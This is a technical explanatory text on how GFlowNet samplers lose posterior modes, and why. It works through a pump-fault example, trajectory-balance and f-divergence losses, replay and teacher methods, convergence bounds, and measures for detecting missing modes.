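A sampler that never draws a cracked pipe has missed a mode. A sampler can also find the mode but miss the variation within it, for example by drawing cracked pipes 20% of the time but always with the same kind of crack. Suppose half of the crack theories involve a small crack, which causes harm with probability 0.8, and the other half a large one, which always causes harm. Drawing only small cracks gives an estimated harm probability of 0.19 instead of 0.21. That error is minor here, but it would be serious if someone wanted to know the chance of the worst accident.

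More training doesn't always correct a sampler that draws hypotheses in the wrong proportions. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studies samplers that build graphs with a graph neural network. Some of these networks can't tell certain steps apart, so they give those steps equal probability even when the steps lead to different graphs. In one test, two graphs had scores of 0.1 and 0.9, and the standard network drew each of them half the time throughout training. The problem went away when the network could examine the graph that each step would produce.

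A sampler may also draw few kinds of hypothesis because the evidence supports only a few. Suppose an inspector X-rays the pipe and sees no crack, and the X-ray misses 1% of cracks. The probability of a crack falls from 20% to about 0.25%, so a correct sampler would draw no crack hypothesis in about 78% of batches of 100. A batch without one therefore looks the same whether the evidence has made cracks unlikely or the sampler has stopped generating crack hypotheses. Telling these cases apart requires scoring a crack hypothesis and comparing its score with those of the hypotheses the sampler drew.

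### Zero loss with a fifth of the posterior missing

Trajectory balance trains the network by comparing a hypothesis's score with the learned total Z times the probability of building that hypothesis. In this example, the three pump theories have scores of 5, 3 and 2, and each can be built in only one order. The sampler below never draws the crack theory, but it draws the other two in the correct ratio.

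| Theory | Score | Correct probability | Sampler's probability | Z × sampler's probability, with Z = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty gauge | 5 | 50% | 62.5% | 5 |
| Worn seal | 3 | 30% | 37.5% | 3 |
| Cracked pipe | 2 | 20% | 0% | 0 |

The last column equals the score for both theories that the sampler draws, so the loss on each is [log(1)]² = 0. If training uses only the sampler's own draws (on-policy training), it never computes the loss for the crack theory, so the network does not change even though the sampler misses 20% of the posterior.

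The same works for any group of hypotheses. If Z is the group's total score and the sampler draws each member with probability R(h)/Z, then Z times that probability equals R(h) for every hypothesis it draws. Three theories form seven such groups, and only the group of all three gives the full posterior. The gauge theory alone is another group, with Z = 5, so a sampler that always picks this top theory has the same loss on its own draws as a perfect proportional sampler.

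A real network seldom gives a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has almost the same effect. Suppose the crack theory comes up once in a million draws. Its loss is [log(0.000008/2)]², or about 154, but it adds only about 0.00015 to the average loss over the sampler's draws. A training run of 640,000 draws has a 47% chance of including the crack theory at least once. If it comes up once in a billion draws, the chance is 0.06%.

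This explains why the bound from Hu and colleagues needs a coverage factor. In the one-in-a-million case, the typical imbalance on the sampler's draws is 0.012 nats, which looks excellent, but the KL divergences in the two directions add up to about 2.5 nats. Half of the mismatch between the sampler and the posterior lies on the crack theory, so the coverage factor is about 500,000. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the distribution of this mismatch in practice, so an engineer who sees a low loss can't use the coverage factor to judge whether to trust it.

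### The harm estimate without the crack theory

Without the crack theory, the averaged probability of harm falls from 0.21 to 0.625 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.0375. That is below the pump's threshold of 0.15, so the system now recommends a restart, as argmax does. The expected cost rises from 15 to 21. The expected squared error of the forecast is 0.196, closer to argmax's 0.210 than to the full average's 0.166.

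However, the output looks better than argmax's. Argmax reports one theory and a harm probability of 0, which might make an operator suspicious. The collapsed sampler reports two competing theories with their probabilities and a small but nonzero risk, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the system had weighed the alternatives.

Drawing more samples narrows the confidence interval around the wrong average, because the interval measures only random variation in sampling. After 1,000 draws, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.034 to 0.041. The 2025 Scientist AI plan suggests using confidence intervals to estimate the error caused by limited computing power. An interval that captures this error would have to be based on something other than the spread of the samples.

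The missing theory also affects the choice of experiments. With all three theories, a test for a crack had an information gain of 0.50 nats. Both remaining theories predict that the pipe is intact, so the same test now has an information gain of exactly 0, while the test of the gauge still has 0.66. A program that samples experiments in proportion to information gain would never choose the crack test, which could reveal its mistake.

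### Two directions of divergence

The reverse KL divergence between a sampler and the posterior averages over the sampler's draws, not the posterior's. Hypotheses that the sampler never draws affect this average only because the others are drawn too often. If the sampler misses a share m of the posterior probability and draws the rest in the right proportions, it overdraws each remaining hypothesis by a factor of 1/(1 − m), so the reverse KL divergence is −log(1 − m). The divergence is 0.22 nats when the sampler misses 20% of the posterior, 0.69 when it misses half, and only 2.3 when it misses 90%.

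The forward KL divergence averages over the posterior instead. A hypothesis that the posterior includes and the sampler never draws makes it infinite.

On-policy trajectory balance and the policy-based method of Niu and colleagues both reduce the reverse KL divergence. That divergence is zero only when the sampler matches the posterior everywhere, so the optimum has no missing modes. But the divergence penalizes a missing mode only lightly, and a network that can't match the posterior exactly may leave some modes out.

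For example, suppose a network can't draw all three pump theories without also drawing the nonsense theories that lie between them, which have a total posterior probability of one in a million. It can either draw only the gauge and seal theories, or draw all three in the right proportions to one another and waste half of its draws on nonsense.

| Sampler | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
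| Two theories, no nonsense | 0.22 | infinite |
| All three theories, half the draws wasted | 6.2 | 0.69 |

Training on the reverse KL divergence would lead to the first sampler, and training on the forward KL divergence would lead to the second. The second is much better for estimating harm, because weighting can correct its estimate but can't restore a theory that the first sampler never draws. Anyone who can compute the scores can weight each draw by its score divided by its probability of being drawn, which gives the nonsense almost no weight and brings the estimate back to about 0.21.

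Fawkes and Hartford give a way to choose between these behaviors by changing the loss. They prove that every f-divergence (a family of measures, including both KL divergences, that apply a convex function to the ratio of two probabilities) has a matching loss that follows its gradient on the sampler's own draws. Most of their experiments use losses with one setting, alpha:

loss = (exp((alpha − 1) × Δ) − (alpha − 1) × Δ − 1) / (alpha − 1)²

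Δ is the log inside the trajectory balance loss, and it is negative when the sampler draws a hypothesis too rarely. As alpha approaches 1, the formula becomes half of Δ², which is ordinary trajectory balance. The table gives the loss when the sampler draws a hypothesis about 20 times too rarely (Δ = −3) or 20 times too often (Δ = 3).

| Alpha | Matching divergence | Drawn too rarely | Drawn too often |
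|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forward KL | 16.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | Hellinger | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | Reverse KL | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | Pearson chi-squared | 2.0 | 16.1 |

Fawkes and Hartford tested these losses on a grid with a mode in each of its four corners and low scores in between. The two losses with alpha below 1 found all four modes faster than trajectory balance did. The Pearson loss stuck to the first mode it found. On molecules, an alpha of 0.75 gave more varied results than trajectory balance, and 1.2 caused collapse. Starting at 0.75 and gradually moving to 1.2 gave the best mix of variety and high scores.

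Their test on handwritten digits is closest to the problem here because the correct distribution is known. They tuned an image generator to produce only even digits, which a correct sampler would draw equally often. Trajectory balance produced too many 0s and 6s, while the alternative losses sampled the digits more evenly.

A lower alpha still can't recover a theory that the sampler never draws, because Δ is zero on every theory it does draw, whichever loss is used. When the crack theory comes up once in a million draws, an alpha of 0 gives it a loss of about 250,000. This raises the average loss from less than 0.0001 to 0.25, but almost every batch would not include the theory, and the rare batch that did would have an enormous loss. That may be partly why the molecule experiments were stable only with alpha close to 1. These losses probably help most by keeping the sampler from losing modes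 that it still visits occasionally.

### Which modes survive

When a sampler finds some modes early, each update makes their hypotheses more probable, so the next batch contains more of them and fewer from elsewhere. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives an example where the target consists of rings. The sampler mostly follows its current policy, with occasional random steps, and may oversample a region it already fits well while misrepresenting other high-probability regions.

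The network is also more likely to find hypotheses that are easy to build. An untrained network that picks evenly among ten options at each step builds any particular three-step theory about once in 1,000 tries and any particular ten-step theory about once in 10 billion. In a million draws, it would build the first about 1,000 times and almost certainly never build the second. Even if the longer theory has most of the posterior, the score can't raise the network's chance of drawing it until the network has built it or something similar. If the network is a language model, the easy hypotheses are those that resemble its training text, so an explanation that nobody has written down is among the most likely to be missed.

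Real scores also contain errors, and collapse can increase their effect. In an earlier example, a false hypothesis that the network overrated by 5 nats took 13% of the draws from a perfect sampler. If the sampler misses the three least probable of the five rival hypotheses, the false one takes 21%. Overrated hypotheses are also less likely to disappear, because high scores produce large updates.

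Sometimes collapse drops the faulty hypothesis instead, and the system's answers improve. Suppose a true theory and an overrated false one compete, and training finds each with probability 0.7, independently. The sampler ends up with both theories 49% of the time, only the true one 21%, only the false one 21%, and neither 9%, so losing one theory helps as often as it hurts. If overrated theories are easier to find, and training finds the false one with probability 0.9, the sampler ends up with only the true theory 7% of the time and only the false one 27%.

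Nobody could rely on mode collapse to drop an overrated theory, even if it did so more often. The operator doesn't know which theories are missing, and another training run might keep the overrated one. The benefit would also disappear as the sampler improved, because a sampler that matched the learned score more closely would find that theory and draw it in proportion to its score.

### Collapse in language models

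Wang, Lu and Wang (2026) measured collapse in language models in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to produce texts with probability proportional to a score, and found two kinds of failure.

In prefix collapse, nearly all the texts begin the same way. They may appear varied because their endings differ, but the model rarely tries other openings. When explaining the pump's shutdown, it would write a thousand different sentences that all start with "The gauge", none of which can be about a cracked pipe. In length bias, the texts are systematically too short or too long. A model that stops too early would miss explanations that need several causes.

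Wang, Lu and Wang attribute both failures to two causes. First, trajectory balance scores only the finished text, so the early words get a weak and noisy signal, and a few high-scoring texts reinforce whatever opening they share. Second, the training replayed earlier high-scoring texts, which covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

One of their tasks is to write an arithmetic expression that equals 24, such as 3 × 8. A computer can list every correct answer, so the researchers could count what the model missed. With ordinary trajectory balance and replay of high-scoring texts, every expression the model wrote was correct, but there were only about five different ones, which a measure of accuracy alone would not show. The divergence sensitive to missing answers was 11.4, while the one in the other direction was 1.3.

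Their remedy has two parts. The first, RapTB, keeps the trajectory balance loss and adds a target for each partial text. If the model writes "3 × 8", then "3" and "3 ×" get some credit, based mainly on the best score reached later in the same text. The second, submodular replay (SubM), chooses earlier texts to train on again for their combination of high scores, variety and range of lengths. Choosing them takes about 10 milliseconds per update.

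| Texts that training replays | Distinct correct answers, trajectory balance | Distinct correct answers, RapTB |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring ones | 5 | 247 |
| Chosen by SubM | 642 | 1,337 |
| Drawn from the complete list of correct answers | 5,198 | 5,221 |

With both methods, at least 99% of the expressions in the first two rows were correct. In the last row, 92% were correct with trajectory balance and 95% with RapTB.

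The remedy raised the number of distinct answers from 5 to 1,337, but that is only about a quarter of what either loss achieved when training could draw on the complete list. The two losses were almost equal in that case, which suggests that the main obstacle was finding the answers, which a search for new hypotheses must do without a complete list.

RapTB also introduces a slight bias. A network that samples exactly in proportion to the score generally does not meet the extra targets, so the best network under the new loss differs from the correct one. Wang and colleagues prove that this difference vanishes as the weight of the extra term goes to zero, but some bias may remain at any fixed weight. This could matter more for a system that reports probabilities than for a search for varied answers.

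Subtrajectory balance, an older approach that checks every piece of a text separately, failed in another way. Its many overlapping checks all involve the probability of stopping, and the model partly satisfied them by making that probability extremely small. With the same replay of high-scoring texts, the model found 325 distinct correct answers, but only 23% of its output was correct. In a task that asked for a sentence about given concepts, every text ran to the maximum of 20 tokens. A larger model reduced the problem but did not remove it. On molecules, 31% of the output was valid with 3 billion parameters and 80% with 32 billion.

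The results on molecules are harder to interpret because nobody listed the correct distribution for this task. With a limit of 15 tokens, trajectory balance produced molecules of five tokens or fewer 86% of the time, compared with 9% for RapTB with SubM. Without the correct distribution, these figures don't establish how long the molecules should have been. The average score also rose from 0.716 to 0.849, but that doesn't prove the sampling was closer to proportional, since a sampler can raise its average by ignoring lower-scoring modes.

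### Tests for missing modes

The most reliable test uses a problem small enough to solve exactly, such as finding the expressions that equal 24 or scoring all 29,281 causal graphs on five variables. Such tests can show that a training method loses modes, but not that it keeps them on a large problem, where each mode is a much smaller fraction of the possibilities. A million draws would cover the five-variable graphs many times over but would include at most about one in four trillion of the roughly 4.2 × 10^18 graphs on ten variables.

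On larger problems, a researcher can take a hypothesis already known to be good and calculate how often the sampler would produce it. If the hypothesis has few build orders, the researcher adds up the probabilities of all of them. If it has many, the researcher uses the backward policy to sample several paths backward from it, and averages the ratio of each path's forward probability to its backward probability. The learned Z times the hypothesis's probability should equal its score. For the crack theory above, the product is 0.000008 instead of 2. This check works even if the sampler never draws the hypothesis, but only for hypotheses that somebody already has.

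Training several samplers separately can help reveal hypotheses that some of them missed. When the loss on a sampler's own draws is near zero, its Z is roughly the total score of the hypotheses it has found. If one run ends with a Z of 8 and another with a Z of 10, the first has missed at least a fifth of the total. Mode counts also give a rough estimate of how many modes exist. If two runs find eight modes each and share six, they have found ten between them, and the method that biologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of about 8 × 8/6, or 10.7. That method assumes that the runs find modes independently. Two runs of the same network will tend to miss the same hard modes, so the estimate will usually be too low, and modes may be missing even when every run gives identical results.

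da Silva and colleagues propose a measure for cases where the full comparison is too expensive. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it is 0.2 for the collapsed pump sampler. Their measure, flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS), takes a small subset of hypotheses, rescales the sampler's probabilities and the scores so that each set adds up to 1 within the subset, and computes the total variation there. It then averages over many subsets.

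For the pump, total variation can be computed separately for each pair of theories. For the gauge and the seal, the sampler matches the scores, so the total variation is 0. For the gauge and the crack, sampling in proportion to the scores would give 71% and 29%, but the sampler gives 100% and 0%, a total variation of 0.29. For the seal and the crack, it is 0.40. The average over the three pairs is 0.23, close to the true value of 0.2.

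In experiments on small sets and sequences, where the true total variation could be checked, its rank correlation with FCS was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences. FCS was also up to 1,000 times faster to compute. Other papers have started to use FCS, including *Signal from Structure* (2026). da Silva and colleagues did not test it on molecules or language.

FCS can fail to detect missing modes because of how the subsets are chosen. The proof that an FCS of 0 means a correct sampler requires every subset to have some chance of selection, but in practice da Silva and colleagues take the subsets from batches of hypotheses drawn with a fixed policy. If that policy never draws the crack theory, every subset contains only the gauge and the seal, and FCS is exactly 0. Their guarantee for the practical estimate also includes the worst mismatch on any subset, multiplied by the number of hypotheses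 divided by twice the subset size. For ten-variable causal graphs and subsets of 128, that multiplier is about 1.6 × 10^16, so the guarantee is uninformative unless the mismatch is almost zero on every subset.

FCS is still better than the usual measures. One common measure, which da Silva and colleagues call Shen's accuracy, divides the average score of the sampler's draws by the average score a correct sampler would get, and caps the result at 100%. In the pump example, a correct sampler averages 3.8. The collapsed sampler averages 4.25, so it gets 100%, and so does a sampler that always draws the gauge theory. When da Silva and colleagues compared samplers on set generation, two they had proved unsound got 100%, while an ordinary trajectory balance sampler that had learned the target accurately got 94%.

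Researchers also count the high-scoring hypotheses that a sampler found during training, or average the scores of the best ones. The two unsound samplers did better than trajectory balance on these measures as well. Both measures reflect how well the search went, which may be all a drug designer needs. They don't show whether the trained sampler would draw those hypotheses again, or how often.

### Starting from theories that people already have

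In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors accept that no practical search can guarantee finding every mode. They compare the search to a visually impaired person with an altimeter trying to find all the mountains in the world. The person can measure the height only at the current spot. Patterns in the terrain may suggest where other mountains are, and luck may help, but only visiting every spot would prove that none is missing. A network that has learned from many theories can likewise predict where other good ones might be, but never with certainty.

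The plan is to give the system every existing human theory as a candidate and have it score each one by its prior and likelihood. If an engineer's handbook of pump faults includes cracked pipes, the crack theory gets its score of 2 whether or not the sampler would have found it, and the harm estimate returns to 0.21. The claim is only that the system will then not overlook a theory that people have already proposed.

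Seeding is a useful safeguard, especially for hazards, since people have written a great deal about how things go wrong. But the training has to include the seeded theories regularly. A theory that appears only once could fade, because later training on the sampler's own draws would not restore it. Choosing the mixture of seeded and sampled hypotheses is a separate problem. Seeding also can't help with a fault that nobody has described, such as a new error in the pump's control software.

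A designer could reserve some probability for theories the system doesn't have. If the reserve is 12% and the designer assumes that every unknown theory predicts harm, the estimate for the collapsed pump sampler rises from 0.0375 to 0.153, just enough to keep the pump off. But this has the same effect as lowering the threshold on the sampler's own estimate from 0.15 to 0.034 for every decision, including those where no theory is missing. The right size for the reserve depends on how much of the posterior the sampler has lost, which these tests can only partly measure.

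## How the choice of training hypotheses biases the sampler

Once a sampler has stopped drawing the cracked-pipe theory, training it on its own draws won't make it start again. Developers therefore add training hypotheses from other sources. This off-policy training can recover a missing mode, but if the network can't fit every score, the choice of training hypotheses affects where it makes errors.

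### Sources of training hypotheses

Trajectory balance needs a trajectory, but the sampler doesn't have to produce it. Starting from any finished hypothesis, the backward policy can remove one piece at a time until nothing is left, and the same steps in reverse order form a valid trajectory. A developer can therefore train on a theory from a pump handbook, on one that the sampler drew an hour ago, or on one that another program proposed. Common methods include:

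- Random steps: at each step, the program ignores the policy with a small probability, say 10%, and picks a step at random.
- Replay: the program stores the hypotheses it has drawn and trains on some of them again. In reward-prioritized replay, it favors those with the highest scores.
- Local search: the program undoes the last few steps of a finished hypothesis, rebuilds it differently, and decides whether to keep the new version.
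- Teacher networks: a second network learns to propose hypotheses that the sampler handles badly.

Random steps work well if the missing theory is only one unusual step away. Suppose each step has ten options and the policy never takes one of the steps that a theory needs. With 10% random steps, the program takes that step 1% of the time. A theory that needs three such steps comes up at most about once in a million tries. Replay can only repeat what the program has already found, and local search stays close to it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, argue that such methods can hardly reach modes far from the explored ones, so they train a teacher.

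### The guarantee for off-policy training

Let μ be the probability that training uses a given trajectory. Training then tries to minimize

average loss = sum of μ × loss over all trajectories

The loss on a trajectory is a square, so it can't be negative. If the training distribution μ gives every trajectory a probability above zero, the average loss is zero only when the loss is zero on every trajectory. A GFlowNet with zero loss on every trajectory draws hypotheses in proportion to their scores. The zero-loss solution is therefore the same for every training distribution that reaches every trajectory. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) state this for trajectory balance in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, and Fawkes and Hartford prove it for their whole family of losses.

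Off-policy training also makes the loss more informative. The pump sampler that draws the crack theory once in a million has an average loss of only 0.00015 on its own draws. If the crack theory makes up 5% of the training hypotheses, the same sampler has an average loss of 7.7, and nearly every batch makes the sampler more likely to draw it.

The guarantee has two weaknesses. A trajectory counts as covered even if training uses it only once in a billion times, and the guarantee applies only when the loss is exactly zero.

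### Two hypotheses that share one value

A network can't store a separate number for each of the 10^18 causal graphs on ten variables. It has to use the same parameters for many graphs, so similar graphs tend to get similar estimates.

Suppose a network has to give two similar hypotheses, A and B, the same flow estimate (the unnormalized amount that the sampler sends to each). A has a score of 1 and B a score of 4. The squared-log loss is lowest when the log of the shared value is the average of the two log-scores, weighted by how much training each hypothesis gets, so the shared value is 4 raised to the power of B's share of the training. An unrelated hypothesis C has a score of 5, and the network fits it exactly. In proportion to their scores, A and B together should get 50% of the draws.

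| B's share of training on the pair | Shared value | Average loss on the pair | Draws that go to A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.15 | 0.17 | 31% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.48 | 44% |
| 90% | 3.48 | 0.17 | 58% |

All three training distributions cover every hypothesis and have the same zero-loss solution, but this network can't reach it, so the sampler differs in each row. The two lopsided distributions have the lowest loss but the least accurate totals, because a network can fit one hypothesis well by fitting the other poorly. A training share of 66% for B would produce a shared value of 2.5, which would give the pair the right total.

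Training stops at these values because no small change in the shared value lowers the average loss. When B gets 90% of the training, raising the value reduces the error on B and increases the error on A, and the two effects cancel when weighted by each one's share of the training. Hu and colleagues describe this kind of stall for networks of limited flexibility.

Now suppose that B's score of 4 is an error and should have been 1. With 90% of the training on B, A's flow estimate rises from 1 to about 3.5, so most of B's error carries over to it. A developer would not find the problem by checking A's score, which is correct.

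Sharing values can also reduce errors. Suppose a large group of similar hypotheses should have the same score, but each learned score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 nat. If the network fits every learned score exactly, its flow to the group is about 1.65 times too high, because random errors inflate the group's total. If the network gives the whole group one value and trains on all members equally, the errors cancel and the flow is correct. But if half the training goes to the tenth of the group with the highest scores, the shared value is 0.78 nats too high and the flow is about 2.2 times too high, which is an example of regressional Goodhart in the choice of training hypotheses.

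### Why developers train more on high scores

Developers still favor high scores because samplers tend to draw too many poor objects. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, call this a primary practical challenge. An untrained network spreads its probability widely, and most of the objects it reaches are poor. In the 2021 molecule work, a line fitted to the trained sampler's log-probabilities against the log-scores had a slope of 0.58, whereas sampling in proportion to the score would give a slope of 1. A slope of 0.58 is like sampling in proportion to the score raised to the power 0.58, so a molecule with 100 times the score of another comes up only about 14 times as often.

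Shen and colleagues found that samplers could stay below the correct average score even after tens of thousands of training rounds. Some earlier studies would have missed this because they checked only whether the sampler's probabilities and the scores ranked objects in the same order, which can be true even when the sampler has a slope of 0.58.

Their replay method takes a fixed share of each batch from the highest-scoring objects seen so far and the rest from the others. If half the batch comes from the top tenth, each top object gets nine times as much training as each of the others. If B is in the top tenth and A is not, this corresponds to the 90% row of the table above.

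They also changed the loss, and changed the network so that it takes as input the object each step would produce. In their biochemical design tasks, the changes improved efficiency and convergence by up to ten times. They measured convergence by comparing the sampler's distribution of scores with the correct distribution. This comparison detects an excess of poor objects, but it doesn't detect a missing mode if other objects with similar scores have replaced it.

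*An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Using a Replay Buffer* (2023) compared training on current draws, on random replay and on the highest-scoring trajectories. The hypothesis was that learning from the most promising trajectories would improve exploration. Later evidence shows that this can fail badly. Wang and colleagues also tried Shen and colleagues' replay method in their test with expressions that equal 24. The table gives the divergence that is sensitive to missing answers, and every row uses the trajectory balance loss.

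| Expressions that training replays | Divergence |
|---|---|
| High-scoring ones | 11.4 |
| Mixed by Shen and colleagues' method | 7.8 |
| Chosen for score, variety and length | 0.44 |
| Drawn from the complete list of answers | 0.07 |

The choice of replayed expressions changed the distribution error by a factor of about 170. Shen and colleagues' method found 104 distinct correct answers, compared with 5 from replaying high scorers alone, but it was still far from the correct distribution. Replaying a varied set of expressions helped much more, though it required a measure of similarity between expressions.

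### Searching for errors and missing modes at once

Kim and colleagues' teacher is itself a GFlowNet, and its score is high where the sampler's loss is high. The teacher's score weights the loss 20 times as heavily if the sampler draws the hypothesis too rarely, and it includes a factor that grows with the hypothesis's own score. In each round, training hypotheses come from the sampler, the teacher or a replay buffer.

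In the pump example, the sampler draws the crack theory once in a million times, and its loss on that theory is about 154. The teacher's score for the crack theory is therefore about 3,100, before multiplying by the factor for the hypothesis's own score. The gauge and seal theories have almost no loss, so the teacher would propose the crack theory nearly every time. As the sampler learned the theory, its loss would fall and the teacher would propose it less often. Kim and colleagues prove that this joint training has a resting point at which the sampler is exact. They report better mode coverage and efficiency on a synthetic problem, two continuous sampling tasks and four biochemical ones.

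However, the teacher computes its score from the learned score. Suppose a false theory should have a score of 0.002, but the network gives it 2. If the sampler rarely draws this theory, the teacher gives it the same score as the crack theory, so the teacher will find both and the sampler will learn to draw both. The same problem affects any search that follows the learned score, including prioritized replay and local search.

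Better exploration may not help much when training finds errors as easily as true theories. In the earlier example, training found a true theory and an overrated false one with probability 0.7 each. If the two have the same learned score, the sampler draws the true theory about 46% of the time on average. Perfect exploration would always find both, raising that share only to 50%. The main gain would be reliability, because every sampler would include the true theory.

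Exploration also finds more errors as it covers more hypotheses. If the network badly overrates one hypothesis in 100,000, a search that visits 1,000 random hypotheses has about a 1% chance of finding one of these errors, while a search that visits a million finds about ten. The number of real modes doesn't grow in this way.

Exploring less is a poor solution because it leaves out true theories along with false ones. Instead, a developer can have experts label a limited number of the hypotheses the teacher finds. A hypothesis with a high score and a high loss is either a mode the sampler has missed or a scoring error, and both are worth knowing about. Envelope sampling selects outputs for labeling on a similar principle. A developer can also add some hypotheses that no score has selected, such as faults from a handbook.

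### Convergence while the training hypotheses change

Most training distributions change as the sampler changes. An update that reduces the loss on one batch can increase the average loss on the next if that batch contains more hypotheses that the network fits badly. Until recently, there was no theory of when training with the usual squared-log loss converges despite this.

Hu and colleagues (October 2026) give a sufficient condition for training to converge when each update changes the training distribution. They define a number ρ that bounds the share of each update's improvement that this change can undo. If ρ is below 1, some improvement remains after each update, and training converges about as fast as it would on a fixed distribution, apart from constant factors. At a ρ of 0.9, for example, the guaranteed progress per update is a tenth of what it would be on a fixed distribution.

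Under their assumptions, the bound on the distribution error has two parts. One is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of updates, so 100 times as much training makes it ten times smaller. The other comes from the network's limited flexibility, as in the shared-value example, and more training doesn't reduce it. Hu and colleagues suggest lowering ρ by adding a fixed share of random exploration, replaying old hypotheses, or making the network that chooses training hypotheses update more slowly than the sampler.

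The result also covers a backward policy trained with a separate objective, as long as its updates shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates so far. To keep the original convergence rate, they have to shrink at least as fast as 1/t^1.5.

This result is more useful for designing samplers than for certifying a particular one. The proof depends on the coverage factor, which nobody can compute in practice. It also requires updates to change the training distribution in a controlled way. A teacher's updates may not, because the teacher moves training toward high-loss hypotheses and has its own learning dynamics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions still need to be checked for neural networks.

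### A loss that falls because the sampler avoids its errors

Dall'Antonia and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, start from the fact that a sampler can reduce the average loss on its own draws either by correcting its probabilities or by no longer drawing the hypotheses whose probabilities it gets wrong.

In the pump example, suppose the sampler draws the gauge and seal theories in the correct ratio, the crack theory's probability varies, and Z always takes its best value.

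| Probability of drawing the crack theory | Average loss on the sampler's own draws |
|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 0 |
| 10% | 0.059 |
| 3% | 0.127 |
| 1% | 0.102 |
| 0.1% | 0.030 |
| 0.0001% | 0.00015 |

The loss rises at first as the sampler gets worse, peaks when the crack theory comes up about 3% of the time, and then falls toward zero. A program that followed the slope of this average downhill would push the crack theory back to 20% if it started above that 3% point and eliminate it if it started below.

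Ordinary training doesn't follow this slope. It treats the current draws as fixed and corrects the probabilities only on those draws, so each draw of the crack theory makes it more probable. But the problem can return when people choose between trained samplers, because picking the run with the lowest loss on its own draws favors the sampler in the last row over the one that draws the crack theory 10% of the time.

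The paper's method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics, uses the avoidance effect in reverse. It adds an extra push to raise a hypothesis's probability only when the sampler draws that hypothesis too rarely. Raising the probability of every high-loss hypothesis fails because some of them already come up too often. They would then come up even more, and training can settle on a wrong distribution. The method needs no second network or new settings.

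In the pump example, the method pushes the crack theory up 2.6 times as hard as ordinary training when the theory comes up in 1% of draws, and about 7 times as hard when it comes up in one draw in a million. The extra push disappears near the correct distribution. But the push acts only when the theory appears in a batch, so the method still needs random steps or another source of exploration.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that the method has the same correct solution as trajectory balance, and that it reduces the spread of the errors at least as fast from any given state. The proof assumes a separate adjustable number for every trajectory, so it doesn't apply to a network that shares values among them. In the example with scores of 1, 4 and 5, training on the sampler's own draws would give A and B a shared value of 2. The new method would raise it to about 2.1 because it gives extra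 weight to B, which the sampler draws too rarely for its score. The shift is small, but it is toward the higher score, whether or not that score is correct.

### Results of the new method

One experiment uses a 31-by-31 grid. The program starts in the center and takes 30 steps, and the correct distribution puts most of the probability on two rings. After 2,600 updates, trajectory balance had an estimated total variation of 0.639, meaning that about 64% of its probability was in the wrong place. Negative Reinforce Dynamics reached 0.110. It also had the lowest average error on the other three distribution tasks, even compared with three methods that train a second network for exploration. One of those, SA-GFN, which rewards novelty, was close on a task with eight separate peaks.

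This is good evidence for small problems. The grid has only 961 end points, few enough to list, and each result is an average over four training runs. Every method got the same total number of network updates, so methods with two networks got half as many rounds of training. On the two-ring grid and one other task, Negative Reinforce Dynamics also did better by elapsed time for much of the training.

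The largest improvement came from a search for short proteins (peptides) that might kill microbes.

| Method | Distinct peptides that passed |
|---|---|
| Negative Reinforce Dynamics | 11,637 |
| ACE (a second network explores what the sampler neglects) | 2,674 |
| Adaptive Teacher (Kim and colleagues' method) | 218 |
| Trajectory balance | 111 |
| SA-GFN | 81 |

The figures are geometric means over four runs, and ACE beat the new method in one of them. More importantly, the same learned score was used to set the training target and to evaluate the results. That score comes from five classifiers, each trained on 170 to 664 known antimicrobial peptides and an equal number of random sequences. A peptide passed if any of the five gave it a probability of at least 0.95.

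A search can do well on this test by finding the classifiers' errors. The classifiers learned to tell known peptides from random sequences, which isn't the same as telling active peptides from inactive ones. Using the highest of five scores adds to the problem, because one overconfident classifier is enough for a sequence to pass. There are about 6 trillion possible sequences of ten amino acids, so if only one in a million passed by mistake, there would be 6 million false passes. The result shows that the method searches widely under a fixed score. Dall'Antonia and colleagues say that it doesn't establish biological activity, and it doesn't show how many of the 11,637 are active.

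The method that best matches a distribution isn't necessarily the best at finding the highest-scoring objects. On eight other tasks, the researchers compared the average log-score of the best 200 objects that each method found. Negative Reinforce Dynamics had the highest average on only one task, while ACE had it on four, trajectory balance on two and the teacher on one, though some of the differences were within the variation between runs.

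### Importance weights and mixed training

A developer can correct for a skewed training distribution with importance weights. Each weight is the probability that a hypothesis should have had in training, divided by the probability it did have. In the shared-value example, B got 90% of the training on the pair and A got 10%. Weights of 0.56 for B and 5 for A give them equal influence and bring the shared value back to 2.

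The weights add noise because A appears in only a tenth of the draws but has half the influence on the result. With these weights, 1,000 draws give only about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. The noise is much worse when the weight is a product over many steps. If each step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1, then 1,000 trajectories of 30 steps are equivalent to about 57 unweighted ones, and 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps are equivalent to less than one.

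The squared-log loss has the right zero-loss solution even without importance weights. Fawkes and Hartford used this property to train language models on math problems with answers generated by a version of the model 50 updates old, without weights or clipping. An optimized version of PPO gave inconsistent results across models with the same delay. These results are encouraging for stability, but they don't show that the models' remaining errors were small or in harmless places.

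Using weights also requires deciding which hypotheses should count most. Weighting A and B equally gives them a shared value of 2, which makes their combined share too low. Weighting them by their learned scores gives 3.0, which makes it too high. If B's score is wrong, part of the error affects A under either weighting.

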